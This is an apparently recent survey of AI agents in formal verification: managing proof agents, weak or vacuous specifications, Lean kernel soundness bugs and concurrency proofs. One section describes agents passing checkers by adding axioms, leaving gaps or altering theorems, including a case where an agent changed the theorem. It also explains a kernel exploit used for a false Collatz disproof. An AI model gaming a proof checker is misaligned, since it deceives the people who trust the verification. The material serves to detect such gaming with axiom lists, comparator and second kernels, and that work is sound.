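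The biggest difference between proving Fermat's Last Theorem and verifying software is the statement to be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, so a program could check that Claude had proved the right thing without anyone reading the 29,500 theorems along the way. A software specification can run to thousands of lines, and usually someone has to write it first.

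Wiles had also supplied a plan for the proof, as the original CompCert proofs did for the Lean port. The xv6 project had no such plan, and the people running it sent nearly six times as many messages as the expert on CompCert4Lean. But the xv6 proof is about four times as long, so the difference per thousand lines is much smaller, with 3.8 messages for xv6 and 2.7 for CompCert4Lean.

### Are managers scarcer than proof writers?

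If one person with agents can do the work of dozens of proof writers, people who can manage agents may now be scarcer than people who can write proofs. Galois observed in 2025 that Claude Code still needed a human "project manager", though this was one author's experience. There seems to be no count of the people who can do that job. The nearest figure is Kleppmann's guess that a few hundred people can write proofs like those for seL4.

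Whether that number is an upper limit depends on whether a manager must already be a proof expert. Most of the people behind the projects described here are proof experts. Zeldovich, for example, worked on xv6 and also co-wrote Anthropic's study with 14 others. This overlap is only weak evidence that managers are scarce, because researchers are usually the first to try a new method and publish the results.

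Other cases suggest that less expertise may be enough. Peng, who steered the Fermat project, works at Columbia's business school, and the student who formalised a paper on rounding had taken a single class in proof assistants. Chen and colleagues say that anyone with an agent can contribute to a project on Prove2Me without knowing Lean or the mathematics. In *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois also expects AI to make verification easier for non-experts, though the company sells formal methods and would benefit from a larger market.

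Each of these cases had help from experts. Contributors to Prove2Me work towards statements that other people have reviewed, and the student started from a finished paper. CompCert4Lean's expert proposed only three technical solutions, but also sent 117 messages questioning or approving the agents' ideas. Someone without that background might have approved the wrong ideas. Spiwack, who offers such expertise commercially, argues that writing specifications is a separate skill from programming and that a project needs both.

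Training new experts may become a problem. Current experts mostly learned by writing proofs themselves, and in Spiwack's experience, people learn where a proof is badly designed from the discomfort of working in it. Someone who only supervises agents doesn't feel that discomfort. Spiwack does not know what could replace it, and a tutorial on prompting agents is unlikely to.

Better harnesses could reduce the need for human managers. In the liblzma project, an orchestrating agent starts and oversees the proving agents, so no person has to schedule them. The harness also enforces rules that a supervisor would otherwise have to repeat. For example, it stops agents from reading generated files of about 100,000 lines and reminds them that a timeout usually means a problem in the proof, not a broken tool. CoCo-Prover's router selects which goals get a resource-intensive attempt. Wesselink and colleagues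 have seen the human role shrink from suggesting proof techniques to monitoring progress and stepping in occasionally.

If a harness had taken over all 951 coordination messages on CompCert4Lean, the expert would have sent the remaining 120 in 45 days, fewer than three a day. As a rough estimate from message counts, one expert could then oversee about nine such projects at once. That is optimistic, because a technical review takes longer than an assignment, and because the port took its specification from CompCert. For a new program, someone would also have to write the specification, or at least check the one that the agents propose.

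## How can anyone tell that the specification says what was meant?

Suppose someone wants a verified sorting program and writes the specification "the output is sorted". An agent can satisfy this with a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The checker would correctly accept the proof. Adding "and contains the same items as the input" fixes the specification, provided that "the same items" means each item appears the same number of times. If each item only has to appear at least once, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3].

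Language models leave similar gaps in specifications. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. A model's specification required the result to have the same length as the shortest list, but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

### Assumptions that can never hold

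An impossible assumption is harder to notice than a missing requirement. A theorem of the form "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if P can never be true, the theorem holds whatever Q is. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026), which tests how faithfully language models translate mathematical reasoning into Lean, includes a clear example of a mistranslation. The test took the correct step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 45" and changed 45 to 51. A faithful translation of the altered step would be false and therefore unprovable. But Kimina, a model trained for such translations, made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise could never hold and the translated statement was provable. Kimina had made x a real number when it translated the original step.

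In a program's specification, the impossible assumption is usually a precondition. A sorting function that requires its input to have a length of both 0 and at least 1 meets any postcondition. Nobody would write both requirements on one line, but they may be in definitions hundreds of lines apart. Verifying a caller exposes the mistake, because that requires proving that the precondition holds. The outermost function has no verified caller, so the mistake can go undetected there.

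Completely empty specifications seem to be rare. Among 7,081 model-written specifications that Verus had accepted along with their programs, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found 104 that excluded every input or allowed every output. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of a small model trained to write Dafny, classifies 60 of 115 failures as specifications that were too weak and only four as trivial.

### Do cheap proofs only move the bottleneck?

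Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs take less effort, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. Their example is a queue shared by several threads. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody must decide whether "correct" refers to memory safety or to the order in which items leave the queue. They must also decide whether memory allocation can fail and which operations happen in a single step. If they choose the wrong property, a valid proof will not show that the queue works as intended.

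A model of a system can also be wrong without any obvious sign. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes asking Claude to model Etcd, a distributed database that uses the Raft algorithm. Claude's model passed the syntax check and ran in the model checker, but it closely resembled the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained very little about Etcd. In another case, Claude Sonnet modelled how ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader. The real code keeps only the latest vote from each server, but the model also kept old votes, so it could reach states that the real system never enters.

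Keles concludes that people should stop talking about "formally verified software" and say which properties of which program someone has verified. For the sorting program, that might be "this version returns a sorted list with the same items, for every list of 32-bit integers". When people heard that seL4 was a verified microkernel, they could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because the authors' reputations depended on it and other researchers had examined the work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, which is far more than researchers can examine in that way.

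Even experts have missed gaps in specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in IronFleet, a distributed system that specialists verified in Dafny. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Other researchers discovered the omission when they disabled the check for repeated requests and the program still verified. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems.

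Still, a specification is usually far shorter than the code and the proof, so people can concentrate on checking it. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a function that sorts the items in every third position of a list and leaves the others alone. It has three clauses: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the other items stay where they were, and the items in every third position are in order. A reader can check this in a few minutes without knowing how the program sorts. Some broad properties need even less interpretation. Hardly anyone wants a library to crash, for example, so Anthropic and Theorem could use one form of theorem for all 239 test entry points.

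The reply is convincing for compilers, compression and cryptography, where people already agree on what the right result is, but less so for software close to its users. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. A short specification can also be wrong in a single clause. If the word "rearrangement" were left out, a program could replace every third item with 0 and still meet the specification. Even "never crashes" does not specify which functions the theorem covers, as the low coverage of the libraries' tests showed.

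### Ways to check a specification

The simplest check is to try the specification on examples. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) took its examples from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A specification should accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For example, a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, should return 1 for the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. A specification that only requires the returned position to contain 20 accepts 1, but it also accepts the wrong answer 3.

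Only tests that include wrong answers can expose a specification that accepts them. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 77% of the tasks when the tests contained only correct answers to accept, and 58% when they also contained wrong answers to reject. Many of the wrong answers came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs.

Examples still miss many errors. Wang, Jiang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications they knew to be good, and their examples caught 82% of them. In one case, the examples missed the deletion of the requirement N > 0 because every invalid input they included also broke some other rule.

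Another method is to plant bugs. The tester changes the program, leaves the specification alone and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still verifies but gives different answers, the specification allows both behaviours. *MutDafny* (2025) automates the changes for Dafny, and Silva and colleagues built on it. One of their programs calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its specification, which the source benchmark had labelled as strong, required only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore verified, although a ladder with one rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1 needs 462 more.

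Both people and language models make this mistake. Silva and colleagues disagreed with 20 of the 218 labels in the human-annotated part of the collection. In 19 of those 20 cases, the annotators had called a weak specification strong. A few of these tasks may have more than one right answer.

Real bugs test a specification better than artificial ones, if a record of them exists. *SWE-Proof* (2026) requires the specification of a repaired program to reject the version from before the repair, and all 1,709 such versions in one of its collections fail. DeepMind did the same with two old bugs in Signal. Rejecting every buggy version shows only that the specification catches the bugs someone thought to include. It can also make the specification look stronger than it is, since an altered program may fail to verify only because its loop invariants no longer fit.

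One can also try to prove consequences that should follow from the specification. If a program returns a sorted rearrangement of its input, then the output is as long as the input, and sorting it again changes nothing. Neither can be proved from a specification that requires only sorted output, and the failed proofs reveal that it omits the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input.

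Silva and colleagues automate the check for one such consequence, that each input allows only one output. Their tool calls the function twice with the same input, and Dafny must prove from the specification alone that the results are equal. For a sorting function, the specification "the output is sorted" fails because it allows both [] and [1, 2] for the same input. The full specification passes, but so would one that required descending order by mistake. A good specification can also fail if it deliberately allows more than one output. For example, seL4's specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready.

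One way to catch assumptions that cannot all be true is to try to prove something that should not follow from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the original proof. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces automatic vacuity checks to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001, and commercial model checkers now include them as standard. A concrete input that meets all the assumptions proves that they are consistent, whereas failing to find a contradiction does not.

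A second specification, written independently from the same description, can expose mistakes in the first. It did so for half of CLEVER's reference specifications. Wang, Jiang and colleagues singled out 61 of their own 762 reference specifications for review and found likely defects in 36. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed to match the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

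But two versions may share a misreading, especially if the same model wrote both. Two specifications that each contradict themselves also count as equivalent, as Sosso and colleagues point out, because neither allows anything. Sometimes two versions differ only because the description is ambiguous. This counts as a failure in a benchmark, but in a real project the agent can ask which meaning was intended.

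For people who can't read Lean or Dafny, an agent can translate the specification back into plain language. This helps reveal missing requirements but works poorly for contradictions, because an accurate translation can sound reasonable even when the assumptions conflict. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a theorem about Fresnel integrals, a family of functions used in optics. Its plain-language version passed as faithful, and only a review of the proof showed that two of the assumptions contradicted each other, which made the theorem vacuous.

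The translation back into English may also be inaccurate. *LeanSide* (2026), a study of students' proofs, had experts compare 1,155 steps with their formal versions. They judged 40 unfaithful, four of them at least partly because of errors in this translation. Having a language model do the reading doesn't help much either. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, and it approved 49.

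### How often do language models get specifications wrong?

Published success rates range from under 2% to nearly 80%, largely because the studies measure different things. One of these studies, *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), tested 25 models with downloadable weights on 26 systems described in English. In another, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models an English requirement and a C program that might or might not meet it.

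| Study | What the models wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Verus specifications for 581 contest problems | passed every example: 78% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 58% (GPT-5.3-Codex), 51% (Claude Opus 4.6), 22–26% (three open-weight models) |
| Yang and colleagues | Rocq specifications for 164 short Python problems | passed all tests: from 1% (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 28% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) |
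| Wang, Jiang and colleagues | Verus specifications and proofs for 762 functions | 42% of those that Verus accepted passed three further checks |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | specifications for 903 faulty C programs | 24–26% faithful to the requirement |
| SIGOPS | TLA+ models of 11 real systems | nearly 100% on syntax, 46% on agreement with the code |
| *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* | TLA+ specifications from English | 8.6% passed the model checker with the best of four prompting methods |

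Several of these figures understate what models can do. Yang and colleagues required a Rocq proof that the specification accepts each test case, and the best model could supply all the proofs for only 30% of the specifications written by human experts, so a score of 28% is close to that limit. Wang, Jiang and colleagues counted a failed proof of equivalence against a specification, even though the two versions may have been equivalent. They also used older models such as GPT-4o. Specula, a later agent from the SIGOPS article's team, gets full marks for agreement with the code on the same systems.

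The most informative results about agents come from Agarwal and colleagues, whose agents could test their drafts and had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Newer models would probably do better. But specifying a problem correctly took more than being able to program a solution. Agarwal and colleagues checked 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly and had also tried to solve with an ordinary Python program, and 153 of those programs were correct.

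Specification errors are worst when the program is faulty, which is also when they matter most. A faithful specification should make a faulty program fail verification. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave models 903 faulty programs without telling them about the faults, and between 4% and 9% of the programs passed verification anyway, depending on the model. In 74 cases the specification was too weak to expose the bug, and in 111 the model had apparently copied the program's wrong behaviour into the specification. More rounds of repair did not reliably help. The number of faithful specifications from GPT-5.5 was highest after one round and lower after the second and third.

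The same tendency appears in mathematics. Experts in the *LeanSide* study found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, the latter often because the model had corrected the student's mistake. Cornish and colleagues found such corrections in all four specialised translation models they tested, and significantly fewer in general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7. They suspect that the specialised models repair false statements because they were trained to produce provable ones.

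Imperfect specifications can still help find bugs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that model-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java projects. Such postconditions are useful as extra tests, but they miss too many bugs to establish that a program is correct.

### Who should write the specification, and who should approve it?

These results suggest that an agent may draft the specification but should not derive it from the code. This is difficult because the proof needs loop invariants, which depend on how the program works. When Wang, Chen and colleagues showed the models only the requirement and the function's signature, Frama-C could verify 9% of correct programs, compared with 23% when the models saw only the code. Asking the models to consider the requirement before the code made no consistent difference on its own.

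A firmer separation seems more promising. Wesselink and colleagues already lock a reviewed contract before the proof work starts, and one could also hide the code from the agent that drafts the contract. None of these studies measures how many faulty specifications the two measures together would prevent.

Someone who knows what the program is for has to approve the specification. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) argues that whether a specification serves its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language can't settle it. In a payment system, an accountant knows when a customer is owed a refund, while a verification engineer can see that a precondition accidentally excludes all refunds. Both should approve the specification unless one person has both kinds of knowledge.

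Human reviewers need to approve only the outermost claims and the definitions and assumptions those claims rely on. If an inner function's specification is too weak, the checker will reject the proof about the function that calls it. *Intent Formalization* adds that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. An agent can also prepare evidence for the reviewers: examples that the specification accepts and rejects, an input that meets all the assumptions, the planted bugs it failed to catch, and the points on which independent drafts disagreed. If the agent later can't prove the approved claim, the reviewers decide whether to change it.

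## Could a proof pass the checker and still be wrong?

Even when people have approved the right specification, a proof that passes the checker can mislead them in three ways, all of which happened in Lean in 2026. The checker may have a bug that lets through an invalid proof. An agent may have proved something other than the approved claim. A program with a sound proof may fail because of a fault in code that the proof assumes is correct.

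### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1. The disproof had no gap markers, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. But it was invalid, as *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains. Three days after it appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, which implies every other statement. With such a proof, one can "verify" any program against any specification.

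The bug concerned types that refer to themselves inside another type. A simplified example looks like this:

```
inductive Box (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Box α n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Box Tree 7 → Tree
```

A `Box` holds one item, and its type includes a number n that the constructor never stores. To process `Tree`, the kernel replaces `Box Tree 7` with a helper type, and the 7 disappears because nothing in the helper type uses it. The kernel therefore never checked that the 7 was a number. An attacker could build a proof of `False` by putting an expression of the wrong type there.

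Ordinary Lean source can't trigger this, because the front end, which turns source text into declarations for the kernel, checks the number and rejects a wrong one. An attacker has to write a metaprogram, a program that builds declarations itself, and use it to send the bad declaration straight to the kernel. A project could also pick up such a metaprogram from a malicious library. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* rates the severity at 6.8 out of 10 and lists every Lean version before 4.32.2 as affected.

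De Moura names no genuine proof that relied on the bug, and an honest author would be very unlikely to use it by accident. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Anyone can rerun old proofs through the repaired kernel, which takes computer time but requires new proof work only if a proof depended on the bug.

It was one of a series. According to Lean's release notes for August and September (Lean, 2026), the developers fixed eight confirmed soundness bugs, which let Lean accept false theorems, and a possible ninth between 22 July and 14 September. AI helped find all of them, so the number reflects a sudden, intensive search more than the rate at which new bugs appear. After the Collatz exploit, de Moura said this was "going to keep happening" (Openwall, 2026).

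### Why use a second checker?

If two groups write checkers separately, a false proof has to get past both. The Collatz disproof needed two unrelated bugs to do that. Nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel ignored, but the version Kumar used had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

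Two checkers can also share a mistake. Nanoda accepted a false proof based on one of the September bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that the extra checking justifies the large amount of memory Lean uses to store complete proof objects for other programs to recheck. When he wrote on 30 July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. But Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs, so there is still no example of a second checker exposing a false proof submitted in good faith.

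Lean now makes the extra check easy. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved it consistent, meaning it can't accept a proof of `False` unless the set theory behind the argument is inconsistent. The official kernel checked that consistency proof, which is slightly circular, but this only matters if the proof happens to exploit an undiscovered bug. Con-leche checks Mathlib, some 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. It could still go wrong if Lean's compiler or runtime has a fault, so the developers also produced a version in Rust.

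Very large proofs are harder to recheck. De Moura wrote in October that the current method does not scale to projects of tens of millions of lines. However, Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted the 17.4-million-line proof in November. DeepMind's Signal proof is less than half that length.

### When the agent proves something else

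*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that agents will learn to exploit proof checkers if training rewards them for getting past one. Most agents don't need a kernel bug, because it is much easier to leave a gap in the proof, add an axiom or change the theorem, as Spiwack's agent did with its SAT solver.

Gaps and axioms are easy to detect. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. An agent that couldn't prove the theorem about reversing a list might write:

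```
axiom trust_me (l : List α) : revAcc l [] = rev l

theorem revAcc_nil (l : List α) : revAcc l [] = rev l := trust_me l

#print axioms revAcc_nil   -- lists trust_me
```

Ordinary proofs depend on at most three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`, so any other axiom in a proof's list of axioms needs an explanation. A gap left with `sorry` shows up in that list as `sorryAx`.

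The list also exposed a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean can settle some statements by running compiled code, which is fast but requires trusting the compiler. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. For an enormous starting position, the function's logical definition gave an empty result, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Anything can be proved from such a contradiction. The kernel was working correctly, and the axiom list had a fourth entry recording that the proof relied on compiled code.

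A changed definition does not show up in the list of axioms. Suppose the agent replaces the definition of `rev` with one that calls `revAcc l []`. The theorem looks the same, and its proof is trivial and needs no axioms, but the theorem no longer compares the fast function with an independent one.

A tool called comparator catches this. A person puts the approved definitions and theorem in a file called Challenge, and the agent submits its proof in a file called Solution. Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes the procedure:

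1. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, so that code in the submission can't interfere with the check, and exports the results.
2. It confirms that everything the theorem's statement refers to is identical in the two files. The new `rev` would fail here.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms from a list of permitted ones.
4. It runs the exported proof through the Lean kernel, and through nanoda as well if the user wants.

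Comparator's result depends on the kernel and the sandbox (Reservoir), so the Collatz exploit could pass when comparator used only the official kernel. The public web version now runs nanoda by default.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried six tricks that all build without an error, five of which seem to prove 2 + 2 = 5. The axiom list revealed two of the tricks, and rechecking with the kernel revealed a third, which had skipped the kernel during the build. The other three altered definitions or types, and both kernels accepted them. Comparator should reject these too if the Challenge file has the right definitions, but an error in the Challenge file can only be found by reading it.

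### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) begins with whether the Lean statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. According to the summary in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the other two are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel also accepts it.

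Buzzard applied the first question to the mathematics that OpenAI released in October. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, he counted around 38, or 13%, for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean file proves only Corollary 5.4 of that paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that it published some formalisations before they were finished. Still, a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper may wrongly assume that the file proves the paper's main theorem.

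Artificial Wasteland checked its own 26 Lean files against the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, and adding more kernels would not have found those overstatements.

Reading the statement is usually easy for someone who knows Lean, but some statements depend on long definitions. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to read because Mathlib already had a reviewed definition. Most programs have no such definition. Compiling a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB.

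A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this is true of OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Such a mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to know whether the written argument holds, but it matters much less for software, where there is seldom a written argument to compare and any valid proof of the right theorem is enough.

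### A buffer overflow underneath lean-zip

lean-zip's theorem is about functions in Lean's logic, but the program that runs also contains Lean's runtime, written in C++, which allocates memory and reads files. In the bug hunt mentioned earlier, kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had Claude run 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in the code written in Lean and one in the runtime.

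To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, the extra 24 being for its own records. A 64-bit sum wraps round at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it comes to

24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps to 23.

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this because lean-zip's unverified archive parser took the size from the file without checking it. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 at the time, so it could affect any program that read files this way, regardless of what had been proved about it.

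CompCert had a similar record. In 2011 researchers tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs, and found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

### Which risks does a proof about the binary remove?

A theorem about lean-zip's binary would have covered the runtime too. If someone had turned the ZIP extractor into a test entry point and stated the crash-freedom theorem that Anthropic and Theorem used, the 156-byte file would have been a counterexample. An agent would have had to fix the bug before it could prove the theorem.

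| Failure | Cases so far | Main defence and its cost | Does a proof about the binary remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the checker | eight in Lean in under two months, with no known effect on a genuine proof | further kernels: under two minutes for Mathlib, but a large machine for the biggest proofs | no |
| Gap, added axiom or altered theorem | common enough that many agent harnesses check for it | axiom list: one command; comparator: a second build and a trusted Challenge file | only the altered theorem, and only if a program generates the statement |
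| Lean file states a different theorem from the paper | about 38 of 290 in OpenAI's release | an expert's time to read the statement and its definitions | no |
| Fault in the compiler or runtime | the overflow in Lean 4 and the text-cutting function | a proof about the binary, or fuzzing, which is cheaper but covers far fewer inputs | yes, for all the code in the binary |

Anyone who accepts proofs from agents should therefore read the statement first, then run comparator with a second kernel. The mismatches are far more common than kernel exploits, and the automatic checks take little compute for all but the largest proofs. According to Lean's September notes, the three bugs fixed in that release matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for developers who compile only their own code. An agent under pressure to get past the checker is an untrusted source, even when it works for those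 developers.

The checker also depends on its own runtime, and a proof about another program's binary doesn't protect that runtime. One of the September bugs was in the 32-bit counter that Lean's runtime uses to count the references to an object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, corrupt the official kernel's memory and obtain a proof of `False`. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected, which is a good reason to choose a second checker written in another language.

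## Which programs remain hard to verify, and what happens when verified code changes?

The theorems that Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries cover only single-threaded programs. Operating systems, databases and web servers run many threads at once, and a bug may appear only when the threads take their steps in one particular order. Two threads with n steps each have (2n choose n) possible orders, because each order is determined by which n of the 2n places in the sequence go to the first thread. That is 6 orders for n = 2, 184,756 for n = 10 and about 138 billion for n = 20.

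Real processors allow results that none of these orders can produce. Suppose x and y both start at 0. One core writes 1 to x and then reads y, while another writes 1 to y and then reads x. In all six orders at least one core reads 1, because the core that writes second reads after both writes. On most modern processors both cores can read 0, since a core may hold its write in a buffer while it goes on to the next instruction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich began their proof about the operating system xv6 with a machine model that had no such delays. Tests on an emulator then produced results that were impossible in the model, so they had to extend it and rework proofs that depended on it.

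### Separation logic

Separation logic lets a proof deal with one thread at a time. It extends the triples {P} c {Q} with a new connective, ∗. The formula P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold for separate parts of memory. Threads that use separate parts can't interfere with each other, so from

{P₁} c₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} c₂ {Q₂}

one may conclude

{P₁ ∗ P₂} c₁ ∥ c₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂},

where c₁ ∥ c₂ runs both at once. This takes one proof per thread, however many orders there are. Data that threads share needs an invariant. If a lock protects the data, a thread may use it only while holding the lock, and must make the invariant true again before letting go.

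The difficulty then lies in finding the invariant. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0, and a lock prevents lost updates. The invariant "the counter holds some number" is true but too weak to prove that the counter ends at 2. A better one uses two imaginary variables, a and b, for the amounts that the threads have added so far:

counter = a + b.

Only the first thread may change a, and only the second may change b. Each thread raises the counter and its own variable together, so at the end a and b are both 1 and the counter is 2. Because a and b exist only in the proof, somebody has to invent them. Such variables are called ghost state.

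When no such division of memory works, the program may have a bug. xv6 wrote to its serial port from two places, one for program output and one for the kernel's own messages. Each had a valid proof that assumed sole control of the port, so the overall proof failed. The failure revealed a real bug, since simultaneous writes from both places could overfill the port's buffer.

### The July 2026 study of Iris

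Iris is a Rocq library for separation logic, and researchers have used it to verify file systems, distributed systems and parts of Rust's standard library. An expert can spend hours or days on one of its harder lemmas. In July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reported an experiment that removed the proof of every lemma in Iris's four core modules and had an agent write new ones. The system, Aria, runs Claude Code with Opus 4.7 in a loop:

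1. The agent receives the name of a lemma and can read its statement, the surrounding definitions and the project's libraries. It has no access to the internet or to old versions of the files.
2. Before each edit, Aria blocks gap markers, new axioms and new imports.
3. Rocq checks the proof step by step. If a step fails or runs for more than 300 seconds, Aria returns its location, the error and the open goal.
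4. The agent tries again in the same conversation, up to 30 times.
5. Once Rocq accepts the proof, a second agent tidies it, and Rocq checks the result again.

Aria proved every lemma in all four collections that it attempted.

| Collection | Lemmas | Proved on the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core modules, in Rocq | 4,257 | 79% | 28 |
| Rust library types such as locks and shared pointers, in Rocq | 217 | 73% | 13 |
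| Theory of regular languages, in Rocq | 318 | 76% | 6 |
| Parts of Iris that nobody had yet moved to Lean | 72 | 90% | 1 |

The core modules took about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days. The average lemma took just over five minutes, and the hardest took 4.7 hours. Earlier provers for Rocq had success rates of between 12% and 48% on collections with little concurrency. The only failures came from Kimi K2.6, a weaker, open-weight model. It proved all 40 lemmas in a small comparison, but elsewhere in the library it often ran out of retries on proofs longer than about 50 lines. Opus 4.7 completed proofs of more than 200 lines.

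A perfect score is less surprising given that experts had, over a decade, worked out the definitions and split the theory into lemmas, each manageable to prove using the earlier ones. Most of these lemmas are about the logic itself, not particular programs. The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training, though the new proofs differ from them except in trivial cases. The agent had no Lean proofs to copy for the 72 Lean lemmas, but Rocq proofs of the corresponding facts exist.

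Kaashoek and Zeldovich had no such groundwork for xv6, and they found agents "not good at reasoning about concurrency". The researchers had to work out the ghost state, the invariants and which function controls which data. Once a function had a clear specification and invariants, agents were effective at proving it.

*VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concurrent Rust code, shows a similar limit. Four coding agents had 20 minutes per task to restore parts removed from existing Verus proofs, with the invariants left in place. In 33 tasks, the agent had to prove that a step of a protocol preserves the invariants. In the other 42, it had to restore updates to ghost state around an atomic operation, which the processor completes without interruption. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agents solved 56 to 64 of the 75 tasks. The seven tasks that no agent solved with that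 model all involved atomic operations, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 later solved five of them.

When all the selected proofs in a module were missing at once, the same agents restored only 5 to 8 of 17 modules. The time limit is probably part of the reason. Aria's longest proof, in the theory of regular languages, took about 5.8 hours, 17 times as long as these agents had for a whole module.

Some designers avoid the problem. Proofcraft (2026), the company that now does much of the proof work on seL4, is extending the proofs to multicore processors by running a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Applications can use all the cores, while each copy of the kernel stays close to the verified single-core version.

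### Other programs that resist proof

Proofs about distributed systems must account for lost messages and crashed machines as well as the possible orders of events. It is possible to prove that the servers never disagree, but proving that they eventually agree requires further assumptions. A 1985 theorem shows that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one server may crash and messages can take arbitrarily long. The theorem about xv6 has a related gap. It limits what may appear on the console but does not require anything to appear, so a kernel that hung forever would satisfy it.

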